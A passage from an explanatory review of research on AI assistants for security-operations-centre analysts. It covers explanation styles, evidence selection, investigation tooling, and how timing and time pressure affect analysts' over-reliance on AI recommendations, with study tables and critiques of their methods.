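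Some interviewees were willing to accept less accurate AI output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One thought extra information would save time even if it was right 60% of the time. By the break-even rule, that depends on how long checking takes. In the earlier example, a case takes 15 minutes by hand and the AI takes 3 minutes to answer. If the AI is wrong 40% of the time, redoing its work adds an average of 6 minutes. Using the AI then takes an average of 13 minutes if checking takes 4 (3 + 4 + 6), which is 2 minutes faster than working by hand, but 17 minutes if checking takes 8 (3 + 8 + 6), which is 2 minutes slower.

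### What experiments with explanations found

People's preferences don't show whether an explanation improves their decisions. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested this with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged 16 alerts, four with each style of explanation.

| Explanation shown with the AI's advice | Correct decisions | Average time | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
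|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 38 | 54 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42 | 63 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58 | 71 |
| Confidence display, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 50 | 78 |

People decided fastest with written reasons, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Explanations of what would change the verdict, such as "this alert would rank lower if the address were not on a threat list", give the analyst something specific to check, but they made people slower and were the most tiring to use. When people could open the reasons as needed, decisions took 2.4 seconds longer than when the reasons were always shown, but were 11 percentage points more accurate.

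Every participant saw an explanation with every alert, so the experiment ranks four explanation styles without showing that any is better than a verdict alone. The trust score measures how much people said they trusted the AI, and a higher score is an improvement only if the AI is trustworthy. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, also warns that the sample is small. Decisions that take 20 seconds in a prototype may not resemble ones that take 10 minutes in a SOC.

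*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do better with less evidence. The tool selects the alert details most likely to matter and shows how each one counts for or against each type of attack, without recommending an answer. Thirteen people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, classified four alerts under each of three conditions.

| Evidence shown | Correct | Time per alert | Confidence |
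|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 65% | 187 seconds | 80% |
| The tool's selection | 87% | 142 seconds | 85% |
| Selection, with the option to see everything | 65% | 183 seconds | 80% |

Participants were faster and more accurate when they saw only the selected evidence. They gave 11 more correct answers out of 52, and seven of those were on the alert chosen to represent false positives, which nobody had classified correctly with all the evidence on screen. All three conditions included explanations, so the gain came from removing material.

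The gain disappeared when people could switch between the two views. On difficult alerts, the views sometimes suggested different answers, and participants didn't know which to believe. This condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed, and experienced analysts might handle the conflict better. An analyst also can't safely rely on a selection that hides the detail that matters. The two experiments leave it unclear how much extra detail to offer on request, because offering it coincided with the best results in one and the loss of the gain in the other.

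There is limited but mildly encouraging evidence that explanations improve accuracy and not only confidence. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, accuracy rose by 21 points with the selection, while confidence rose by only five and trust in the explanations fell slightly. In Rajhans's experiment, trust and accuracy rose together. But neither study reports how people responded to a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict. The Microsoft phishing trial included wrong verdicts with plausible reasons, and analysts who saw them missed far more of the attacks the AI had cleared.

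*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes an experiment to test whether the content of an explanation matters, in which some analysts reviewing transactions receive random or irrelevant explanations. If they perform as well as analysts who receive real ones, the benefit comes only from having something to read.

Working SOCs also have practical problems, which Ndichu and colleagues list as poor integration with existing tools, explanations that don't correspond to security concepts, and delays while the software computes them. If an explanation arrives after the analyst has decided, it adds reading without helping the decision.

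### One alert with evidence an analyst can check

Banstola and colleagues' report on their earlier test includes an example of the university assistant's work. On 19 November 2025, a machine on the university network contacted a server at 100.25.116.109. The traffic matched a rule for malware called SteamCleanup, which receives commands through the domain rt-guard.com. The assistant searched two sets of connection logs, VirusTotal, the record of which device held which internal address, and the staff and student directory. It concluded that the machine was probably compromised and recommended isolating the machine and blocking the domain.

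The researchers present this as a successful investigation, and the machine may well have been infected. But the draft called the domain a "confirmed" SteamCleanup server because 17 of 95 VirusTotal scanners had flagged it, and those flags don't show which malware uses the domain. The assistant also took repeated connections as a sign of malware contacting its server for instructions, a conclusion that requires checking the timing of the connections.

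The table breaks the conclusion into statements that an analyst can check separately against the log entries in the example. All times in the table are in UTC. The original address record was in US Eastern time, five hours behind the alert, which could easily mislead a hurried analyst.

| Statement | Evidence to open | Doubt to include |
|---|---|---|
| The domain has a bad reputation | VirusTotal page: 17 of 95 scanners flag it | No scanner flags the server's numerical address |
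| This Windows machine contacted the server | Connection at 19:25:54; address record at 19:23:35 | The alert's first connection, at 19:22:11, came before both and could involve another machine |
| The contact was repeated | Connections at 19:23:15 and 19:25:54 | They used different ports, and two times can't establish a regular pattern |
| Malware is running on the machine | No direct evidence | The assistant didn't check which program made the connections |

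Each piece of evidence should link to the original record and include the query that found it, so that the analyst can check whether the AI searched for the right machine and time period. The finding should also show how analysts closed earlier alerts from the same rule and whether other machines contacted the same domain. If no such history exists, the analyst needs to know that.

The two recommended actions depend on different rows. The domain's reputation may be enough to justify blocking it, since few people are likely to need that domain. Isolating the machine cuts its owner off from the network and depends mainly on the last row, so the analyst's next step is to find out which program opened the connections.

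## Fitting AI help into an investigation

To find out which program opened those connections, the analyst has to leave the AI's report and search the machine's own logs. Investigations involve a lot of this context switching. Each switch takes a few seconds to open a tool and copy an address into it, then more time to get back to the earlier line of thought. An AI assistant can reduce this switching, or add to it by giving the analyst another window to check.

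### How analysts gather evidence without help

In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues had five first-tier analysts in a commercial SOC think aloud while each investigated 80 alerts, for a total of 400 investigations. The analysts were interns with about three months' experience. Real attacks were too rare to wait for, so the researchers replayed traffic from ten attacks into the SOC's sensors, which produced 22 of the 200 different alerts.

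The interns did not follow a common order of steps. One opened a log, checked an address's reputation, realised it was the wrong log and started again, going through this cycle eight times on a single alert. In 160 investigations, analysts left the SIEM to look for evidence of an attack in outside services such as VirusTotal. Analysts also relied on memory. They often remarked that an alert was common, but only one searched the SIEM to see how often it had fired before.

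Skipping a step isn't always a mistake. In 24 investigations, analysts dismissed an alert because a web server had returned a "404" error, meaning that the requested page did not exist, so the site's reputation hardly mattered.

Switching can also take far more than a few seconds. *Non-Disruptive Disruption* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues) describes a multinational company's SOC where two of the researchers spent six months. Analysts there needed ten or more tools and other resources, and the SIEM had its own query language. An analyst who couldn't write the right query in a reasonable time would ask the affected employee instead. The alert then stayed open until the employee replied.

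### A support panel inside the SIEM

Kersten and colleagues added a panel to the SIEM's alert list to make investigations more orderly. The panel has a tab for each of four kinds of information, fills in the simple facts and offers ready-made queries that analysts can run with a click. It gives no verdict, so the results concern where help is placed and how it is organised, not the quality of a machine's judgement.

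About a year after the first study, four other interns used the panel on 18 of the same alerts, for a total of 36 investigations. The table shows how often analysts gathered each kind of information.

| Information | Attack alerts, no panel | Attack alerts, panel | Other alerts, no panel | Other alerts, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule detects, and whether the alert is in scope | 80% | 100% | 49% | 100% |
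| Earlier and surrounding alerts | 50% | 100% | 48% | 75% |
| Logs and facts about the internal machine | 98% | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| Evidence about the attacker and the attack's success | 89% | 100% | 54% | 69% |

Analysts with the panel gathered more information with fewer actions, at least on attack alerts, where the median was 5.5 actions instead of 8. On other alerts, the median was four with or without the panel. Some analysts kept investigating after they had enough information to dismiss an alert. One established that no connection had succeeded, then checked the attacker's address anyway. Nearly all alerts in a real queue are harmless, so a panel like this might save a SOC little work overall, but it would help in the few cases where delay does the most damage.

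The researchers take fewer actions to mean faster work, but they did not report times. Running a ready-made query and writing one from scratch may each count as a single action, so the count could understate the time saved. It could also overstate the time saved if analysts spend most of their time reading the results. The group with the panel handled only 20 investigations of attack alerts, and the figure of eight actions covers some attack alerts that this group never saw. With four people in one group and five in the other, a couple of fast workers could account for much of the difference.

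*‘Give Me Structure’* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment, tested whether analysts also decide better when they follow the four-stage procedure on which the panel is based. Five interns learned to check whether the alert was relevant, then examine other alerts, then examine the internal machine, and finally look for evidence of an attack. Another five worked in their own way.

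The trained group judged 92 of 100 alerts correctly and the untrained group 82. The whole difference came from attack alerts. The trained group recognised 39 of 44, and the untrained group 29. Two of the five untrained analysts made nine of that group's 15 misses, so the procedure may mainly help people who would otherwise do badly. The trained interns also had extra teaching and filled in a worksheet for every step. A worksheet could easily slow an investigation, and the experiment doesn't show whether the more accurate group was also slower.

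### A chat window beside the investigation

The analysts at eSentire had a more basic setup, in which they pasted text into GPT-4 on a separate browser page. Singh and colleagues classified all 3,090 queries. Analysts wanted help with commands in 31% of them, usually to learn what a command did, and with writing or editing text in 22%. Another 11% concerned scripts and search patterns. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%.

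Analysts used the model much as they might use a reference book, and most exchanges were brief. Based on the published counts, about seven in ten exchanges consisted of a single query, and more than nine in ten had no more than three. When an analyst sent two queries, the median time between them was two minutes. The average answer was 161 words long, which takes about 40 seconds to read.

The analysts didn't use the model very often, either. Together, the 45 of them sent about ten queries a day over almost ten months, and one analyst sent about 600 of the total. Daily use rose from fewer than ten queries in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 early in 2024, but 11 analysts accounted for most of that growth. Thirteen others stopped using the model within two months. Nine of those showed no sign of frustration, while one stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after the model refused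 a request.

Singh and colleagues recommend building AI help into the SOC's dashboards, so that analysts can ask about a command without leaving the alert. This is sensible advice, but the study didn't compare built-in help with a separate chat window. It also had no data on triage times, the accuracy of the model's answers or whether analysts reached the right decisions. Growing use suggests that some analysts found the chat window worth the trouble of switching to, but it doesn't show that they worked faster.

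### Why so few analysts asked for a verdict

CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency that analysed the eSentire data, takes the 4% figure as a sign that analysts preferred evidence and context to a direct answer. Singh and colleagues suggest that assistants should show evidence by default and leave out labels such as "malicious".

Another possible explanation is that analysts asked the questions the tool could answer. The model had no connection to eSentire's systems and couldn't search the internet, and company rules barred analysts from pasting in confidential data. To get a useful verdict on the Miami–London logins, an analyst would first have to look up the user's normal devices and travel, and might then not be allowed to share them. An analyst asking about an unfamiliar command would only have to supply the command.

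Analysts may also have received judgements without asking for them. When they asked what a command did, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious features, described the risk and recommended a next step. An analyst who reads that a command tries to log in without a password has already learned much of what a verdict would tell them. The 4% figure measures only what analysts asked for, so it is weak evidence of how much the model's opinion influenced their decisions.

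Later interviews lend some support to the missing-data explanation. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all with experience of language models. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as reports, but a majority rejected them for incident analysis, saying, among other reasons, that the models lacked context and knowledge of the organisation. They put more of the blame on their own SOCs, which weren't ready to use the models, than on the models themselves.

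Both explanations could be partly right. The university's analysts kept about two-thirds of the verdicts from an assistant that could search the logs, so they would accept a well-informed opinion, but it's unclear whether they would have asked for one. A fair test would be to give the same analysts a model that can read the alert, then measure whether they request verdicts more often. The 2023 version of GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models, which is another reason not to assume the 4% figure will last. CSIRO plans to study two years of data on eSentire's analysts and include the analysts' own accounts, which should at least show whether the habit changed.

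### What a built-in tool needs

Putting the assistant inside the SIEM saves some copying, but it doesn't help much if the assistant still can't reach the evidence. At the company that Hahn and colleagues studied, the SIEM's vendor launched an AI tool for writing queries, available beside the product. But alerts often involved data that the vendor had no permission to see, which limited how much the tool could help.

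The researchers built their own tool for writing queries and gave it internal documents describing investigation steps and the matching queries. Analysts said it got them richer data and reduced the need to contact employees. The researchers didn't time any of this, but if the analysts are right, the tool removed one of the longest waits in an investigation, whereas moving a chat window into the dashboard would save only seconds.

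The documents took effort to produce because analysts knew how they investigated but had never written it down. The work lagged until the SOC's director required it. Once analysts saw the results, they asked for a way to add details from the alert's logs. At first, many didn't understand how to use the tool or what data it could access, and the researchers had to redesign parts of the interface. One analyst thought fewer features would make the tool more useful. A month after the researchers left, two of the three analysts they contacted said the tools were still in use.

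### Help on request or with every alert

An assistant can investigate an alert only when an analyst asks, or it can investigate every alert and display the results. Waiting for a request delays the answer, but displaying everything makes analysts read reports they don't need.

Suppose an analyst gets 100 alerts in a shift. Eighty are easy and take 3 minutes each by hand, and 20 are hard and take 20 minutes each. An AI report cuts the analyst's work on a hard alert to 8 minutes but takes 3 minutes to prepare. On an easy alert, the report saves no work and takes a minute to read.

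| Arrangement | Easy alerts | Hard alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 240 minutes | 400 minutes | 640 minutes |
| Analyst requests a report on hard alerts and waits | 240 minutes | 220 minutes | 460 minutes |
| Every alert displays a report | 320 minutes | 160 minutes | 480 minutes |
| AI prepares every report, analyst opens the hard ones | 240 minutes | 160 minutes | 400 minutes |

The best arrangement here is to prepare reports in advance and let analysts choose which to open. Displaying every report would be better than making analysts wait for each one they request only if they could get through an unneeded report in less than 45 seconds.

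The example assumes that analysts can tell which alerts are hard. An attack that looks like a familiar false alarm gets 3 minutes and no help, and the interns in the think-aloud study often trusted their memory of what was common. A SOC could have the software automatically display a report when it contains something a quick look would miss, such as a second alert on the same machine. A fixed rule could trigger this, so it needn't depend on the AI's assessment of the case. Displaying a verdict before the analyst has made a first judgement may affect the decision as well as the time it takes.

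### One suggestion or a dialogue

In the ContextBuddy experiment, participants, nearly all newcomers, did better with one selection of details from the tool than alone with everything on screen. They lost that gain when they could switch between that selection and the full display, a condition that Singh and colleagues call "iterative" and designed to resemble a dialogue. The experiment is the closest thing in security work to a test of whether more conversation makes for better teamwork, as people who design assistants often assume.

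The comparison between working alone and receiving one selection from the tool is reasonably fair, because seven people worked alone first, the other six started with the tool's selection, and the researchers swapped the two sets of alerts. The dialogue always came last and always used the same third set, which may have been harder even though the researchers had matched the alerts for similarity. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of dialogue from the effects of order and alert set.

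There was also little dialogue. Participants couldn't ask why a detail mattered or what would settle the case, and many saw the two views as two versions of the tool.

Still, the pattern of mistakes is informative. With the dialogue, everyone classified both easy alerts correctly. The trouble came with the two alerts that the underlying AI tended to get wrong:

| Correct answers out of 13 | Alone | One selection | Dialogue |
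|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless activity that looks like an attack | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Attack that looks harmless | 11 | 12 | 8 |

An analyst would most want a second opinion in these cases, but they are also the ones where the two views conflicted. An assistant that offers another view should therefore identify the evidence that would decide between them.

No suitable record of real analysts' choices existed, so Singh and colleagues trained software agents to investigate alerts and taught the tool to imitate those agents instead. In simulations, the tool usually helped the agents, but in about 15 cases an agent abandoned a correct answer after taking the tool's suggestion.

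Analysts in working SOCs also rarely had a dialogue with the AI. Those at eSentire mostly asked one question, and those at the university seldom replied to a draft. Supporting a single, well-prepared answer is probably a better first priority than making the assistant more conversational.

### Fixed or adjustable behaviour

Analysts reach the same conclusion in different ways. At the university SOC, some looked up every outside address before checking the internal logs. Others identified the machine first and skipped the lookups if the traffic had an innocent explanation. Banstola and colleagues concluded that a fixed procedure would suit some analysts and irritate others, so they let analysts write the assistant's instructions.

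In the think-aloud study, analysts following their own habits didn't look at earlier or surrounding alerts in half of their investigations, even when the alert came from an attack. If an analyst writes such a habit into an AI assistant's instructions, the assistant will skip the same step on every ticket, and its tidy reports won't show that the step is missing.

A SOC can avoid most of this by specifying what evidence every report must contain and letting the analyst choose the order and layout. Kersten and colleagues' panel works roughly this way, showing all four kinds of information without requiring analysts to go through them in sequence. For simple alerts, the SOC could require less evidence, because the panel's users sometimes collected evidence that no longer mattered.

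Someone also has to keep the instructions current. If six analysts each maintain their own version, all six have to update it when the SOC adds a new log source. A shared version that analysts can adapt reduces this work and lets a senior analyst see where individual versions differ from it.

### Why practitioners adopt or drop AI tools

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 892 Reddit posts from December 2022 to September 2025 about language models in security operations, and sorted the opinions in them by subject.

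| Subject | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| What the tools can do | 174 | 97 |
| Speed and workload | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 |
| Working without supervision | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

People chose what to write about, and few would post to say that a tool had been reliable. The 55 complaints against three compliments therefore don't mean that the tools usually failed.

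Accounts of speed vary widely. One senior analyst reported that triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to under two. Another practitioner, whose team had replaced its SOAR platform with an AI-driven system, said that correcting the AI took nearly four times as much effort as dealing with incidents. Both accounts are compatible with the break-even rule.

General-purpose chatbots had the most users. Of 200 posts from people already using AI, 103 mentioned general-purpose tools and 37 mentioned products made for security. But of the 123 posts from people still considering or testing AI, 58 mentioned security products and 28 mentioned general-purpose ones. Users most often described help with scripts and queries (28%) or reports (26%), while 18% mentioned triage and incident response.

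Nath and colleagues attribute this to control. An analyst can try a chatbot on one small task, check the result and close the window. A security product needs a budget, access to company data and connections to other systems, so managers have to commit to it first. The chatbot is therefore the easiest option to start using, even though it requires the most copying between windows. A SOC that judges demand for AI by how much its analysts use a chatbot may be measuring how easy the chatbot is to access more than how useful it is in investigations.

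In 20 posts, people said that they or their organisation had tried a tool but not adopted it, mainly because of poor performance or high cost. One poster said a single call to a model cost a few cents. At five cents a call and 20 calls per investigation, examining 3,000 alerts a day would cost $3,000 a day, which weakens the case for preparing a report on every alert. In eleven posts, people preferred ordinary automation, which gives the same result every time and does many routine jobs well enough. Another ten posts described company restrictions on public chatbots, mostly out of fear that staff would paste in confidential data.

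Reddit users may be keener on new technology than most practitioners, and nobody could verify the posters' jobs. All but 29 of the posts came from a single forum. The posts are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each reason is.

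## When to show a recommendation under time pressure

If an AI assistant finishes its report while an alert is still in the queue, the SOC can show the report as soon as the analyst opens the case, only after the analyst records a first verdict, or only for some alerts. Showing it immediately usually saves the most time, but the analyst then sees the AI's answer before looking at any evidence.

No published experiment seems to have varied time pressure on SOC analysts to find out which way of showing a recommendation works best. The Microsoft phishing trial gave every group the same time conditions. The experiments that did vary time pressure used logic puzzles, tissue samples, hotel reviews and essays, so their results may not apply to security alerts.

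### How a deadline changes the use of advice

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research which found that people under a deadline take in less of the available information and stay closer to the first answer they see. The second effect is called anchoring. People start from a given answer, adjust away from it as evidence comes in, and stop adjusting too soon. With less time, they stop even sooner.

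Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express anchoring as a formula. In a simplified form, it is

*odds of an attack = starting odds × odds from the evidence × (odds from the AI's advice)^weight.*

A weight of 1 gives the AI's advice its proper influence, and a higher weight means anchoring. Suppose the AI wrongly attributes the Seattle–Moscow logins to a VPN, a verdict it gives four times as often for harmless alerts as for attacks, and the analyst starts with even odds. Evidence from the provider records doubles the odds of an attack, and a newly registered authentication method triples them.

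| Analyst's situation | Calculation | Odds of an attack | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes both checks, weighs the AI correctly | 2 × 3 × ¼ | 1.5 to 1 | Escalate |
| Has time for the provider check only | 2 × ¼ | 0.5 to 1 | Dismiss |
| Makes both checks, gives the AI a weight of 2 | 2 × 3 × (¼)² | 0.375 to 1 | Dismiss |

An analyst who has time for only one of two checks can reason correctly and still dismiss an attack. More time would help that analyst. An analyst who makes both checks but gives the AI's answer too much weight already has the evidence, and might do better by judging that evidence before seeing the answer. Most experiments measure how often people agree with the AI, which doesn't show whether they lacked evidence or relied too heavily on the AI.

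Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of time by asking 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course. Each person saw the AI's prediction from the start, had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, and could not move on early. In eight cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction that participants had enough knowledge to question. People rejected these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

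On the other 28 cases, people disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. Yet going by the published accuracy figures, the AI was also wrong on seven of those. Extra time seems to have helped only when people knew something that contradicted the AI, so making analysts wait is of little use if they have nothing to check the answer against.

### Advice before or after a first answer

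Swaroop and colleagues directly compared different timings of advice. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The inferior medicine earned half a point, so the AI's accuracy was 70%.

In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. One group never saw a recommendation, a second saw it with the puzzle, and a third saw it after giving a first answer, which they could then change. For a fourth group, each puzzle was randomly assigned one of these three arrangements. Half the participants had a clock for the whole session and a timer that suggested 60 seconds per puzzle. Over-reliance here is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people accepted.

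| Advice | Accuracy, no timer | Seconds, no timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds, timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86 | – | 51% | 44 | – |
| Shown first | 77% | 76 | 41% | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 79% | 79 | 36% | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Mixed | 73% | 76 | 50% | 73% | 54 | 44% |

Without a timer, the three arrangements with AI did not differ significantly on any measure. The timer made everyone faster, but it made people who saw advice first much faster than the rest and raised their over-reliance from 41% to 59%. Their accuracy was still about the same as in the other groups with AI.

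By the usual measures, showing advice first was the best choice under time pressure. At these speeds, a person gets through about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and scores about 22 points with advice first, compared with about 22 puzzles and 17 points with advice second. People without AI did far worse than either group under time pressure.

The 15-point gap in over-reliance between advice first and advice second came with no clear loss of accuracy, partly because it applies only to the 40% of puzzles on which the AI was imperfect, so it amounts to about six puzzles in every 100. Half of the imperfect recommendations also earned half a point. In a SOC, a few extra accepted errors would likewise barely change average accuracy, even if every one was a missed attack.

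In one respect, the comparison slightly favours showing the advice second. Participants who saw it second had a suggested 60 seconds for a first answer and another 20 to revise it, so they may have felt less pressure than those who had 60 seconds in total.

Security research offers a little support for asking analysts to commit first. In Rajhans's alert-triage experiment, people made an initial judgement before reading the AI's explanation. They then changed that judgement in 12% of cases when the explanation was a confidence display, and in 23% when they could also open written reasons. So making a judgement first doesn't stop people from using advice. But the experiment had no deadline and no group that saw the advice first.

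### Advice on only some cases

Showing advice on only some cases can make people trust it more. Without a timer, when people in the mixed group saw advice first on a puzzle, they accepted significantly more imperfect recommendations than people who always saw advice first. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect. It disappeared when people were timed, perhaps because time pressure had already increased over-reliance.

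The mixed group got its advice at random, which no SOC would do deliberately. Swaroop and colleagues describe an earlier study by Noti and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Showing advice only when the AI was more likely than the person to be right improved predictions overall.

Case difficulty seems to be a useful guide to when to show a recommendation. Among people in the mixed group who tended to over-rely on the AI, accuracy on hard puzzles under pressure was 55% with advice first and 70% with advice second. On easy puzzles, they did about equally well either way and were faster with advice first. People who relied on the AI less were accurate on hard puzzles even with advice first, so delaying it mostly slowed them down. This analysis came after the experiment and divided the participants into small groups, so it justifies testing the idea on alerts but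 doesn't prove that it works.

The researchers made the easy and hard puzzles look alike. Some easy and hard alerts also look alike, so analysts can't always be relied on to decide which cases need an independent look.

### Habits that outlast the deadline

In Swaroop and colleagues' smaller experiment, 159 people each worked through four five-minute blocks, two with a timer and two without.

| Advice | Accuracy, no timer | Seconds, no timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds, timer | Over-reliance, timer |
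|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 63 | – | 59% | 41 | – |
| Shown first | 74% | 48 | 51% | 72% | 39 | 56% |
| Shown after a first answer | 75% | 65 | 37% | 75% | 56 | 42% |
| Mixed | 70% | 61 | 59% | 65% | 44 | 65% |

In this study, the timer did not significantly increase over-reliance on advice shown first. The order of the blocks helps explain why, since people who started without a timer worked slowly at first but stayed fast after one timed block, even when the timer was off. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that people learned a quick way of working under pressure and kept using it.

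Practice could produce the same pattern, because nobody in this experiment did all four blocks without a timer. The larger experiment provides a rough check. Its untimed participants also worked for 20 minutes, but they averaged 76 seconds per puzzle with advice first, compared with 48 seconds in the untimed blocks here. They were also slower in the other three arrangements, by 14 to 23 seconds. Practice alone therefore probably doesn't explain the speed, although the two experiments had different participants and the shorter blocks here may have changed how people worked.

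If the same thing happens in a SOC, analysts who rush through a major incident may keep accepting advice quickly after the queue returns to normal. A manager can check for this by comparing how quickly analysts accept advice in the weeks before and after the incident, since decisions during the incident will be fast in any case.

### Experts who switch to wrong advice

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a task that, unlike a puzzle, let people use their professional knowledge. The 28 participants were pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first without AI and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on screen. Half the images in each round had a 10-second countdown.

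Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. The researchers therefore counted a switch as harmful when someone's first estimate was on the correct side of 25% but moved to the wrong side after they saw an incorrect AI estimate.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful switches | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
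| Movement towards the AI, all cases | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. The last row shows how far people moved towards the AI. Someone who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 40% has moved halfway and scores 0.5. The rise from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure was statistically significant. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to use the same 560 estimates, reports that confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale.

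The larger errors are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. Each column has 19 cases and the errors vary widely, so a difference of 8.4 points could easily be chance, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test it statistically. Some of the switches may also be unrelated to the AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, and no group repeated the estimates without AI, so it is unclear how many people would have changed their estimates after two weeks anyway.

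The 7% also understates the risk when the AI is wrong, because the advice was good in many of the 280 cases. Even so, these experts crossed the 25% line in the AI's direction only 67 times in 560, and 29 of those changes corrected a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that reluctance to take advice may be the bigger problem among specialists.

An alert verdict is either right or wrong, so it can't have an error that grows from 19 points to 28. The closest equivalent in a SOC might be an estimate of how many machines an intruder has reached, because a hurried analyst could accept a figure that is much too low.

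### Which part of the decision the deadline squeezes

When analysts are asked for a first answer before their final decision, a deadline can apply to either stage. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, limited the time for the first look and the time for the final decision separately. The effect of shortening the first look varied by task. People with more time for the final decision were more likely to follow the AI, though participants in general tended to keep their first answer.

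If an analyst spends most of the available time reaching a first verdict and then glances at the AI's answer, that answer may have little effect even when it is right, because the analyst has already anchored on the first verdict.

Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation doesn't always protect people from bad advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to pick out fake hotel reviews. Everyone gave a first answer, saw the AI's and could then change their own. In one condition, people earned a bonus only for a correct answer within 30 seconds. That group averaged 20 seconds, compared with 30 in the untimed conditions, so they hurried more than the limit required.

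The deadline made people who also read an explanation written by ChatGPT less likely to correct a wrong answer after good advice and less likely to keep a right answer after bad advice. The explanations sounded reasonable for either verdict because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to justify whatever label the AI had given. People are also barely better than chance at spotting these fake reviews, at about 55% accuracy, so participants had little reason to defend their first answers. Half of the AI's advice was wrong, a far higher error rate than a SOC would accept in a tool it kept using.

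One experiment found no increase in over-reliance under time pressure. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 485 people short reasoning problems and a chatbot they could consult, and set some of them a 30-second limit. The limit lowered accuracy from 52% to 39% on problems where the chatbot was available. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without, and its correct answers 67% of the time with the limit and 80% without.

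People already accepted three-quarters of wrong answers, so over-reliance had less room to rise than in the alien puzzles. They also had to open the chat and ask for advice, which takes time they lack under a deadline. The effect of time pressure may therefore depend on whether advice is already on the screen.

On longer tasks, people who start without AI can use up the time when its advice would have helped. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people read seven documents about a polluted town and write an essay on whether to accept the polluter's offer. Some could use a chatbot for the first third of the time, others for the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays gained points for valid arguments and good use of sources, and lost points for errors.

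| Chatbot available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end. Many in the late group said they couldn't use it effectively in the time left. With 30 minutes, the late group did better, but none of the differences between individual groups was statistically significant.

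With ample time, people who had the chatbot throughout also remembered significantly less of the documents than people who never had it. Those who got it late wrote essays that were less one-sided than those of people without it, and made about as many arguments. A half-hour investigation that ends in a handover resembles this task more than a two-minute triage decision does. If there is time, an analyst who reads the logs before seeing the AI's recommendation may be better able to explain the case to the next person.

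### More time for doubtful advice

A SOC could also show advice first on every alert and slow analysts down only where the AI is likely to be wrong. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues tried this in a second experiment with 479 people. One group had 25 seconds per student when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Another group had the same times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low. The table shows how participants did when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low.

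| Group | Correct |
|---|---|
| No AI advice, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| Advice, 18 seconds for every case | 36.4% |
| Advice, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% |
| Advice, more time when confidence was low | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference. It helped when people also saw a label marking the AI as unsure, but the experiment doesn't establish whether the label would have worked without the extra time. People given extra time with no explanation also agreed less with the AI's confident predictions, perhaps because the pauses made the AI seem worse than it was.

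On these cases, even the best group that saw advice did much worse than people who saw none. This supports hiding doubtful advice at first more than it supports slowing the analyst down after showing it. But the benefit was limited to these cases. Over all cases, every group scored between 61% and 62%.

### What may not carry over to a SOC

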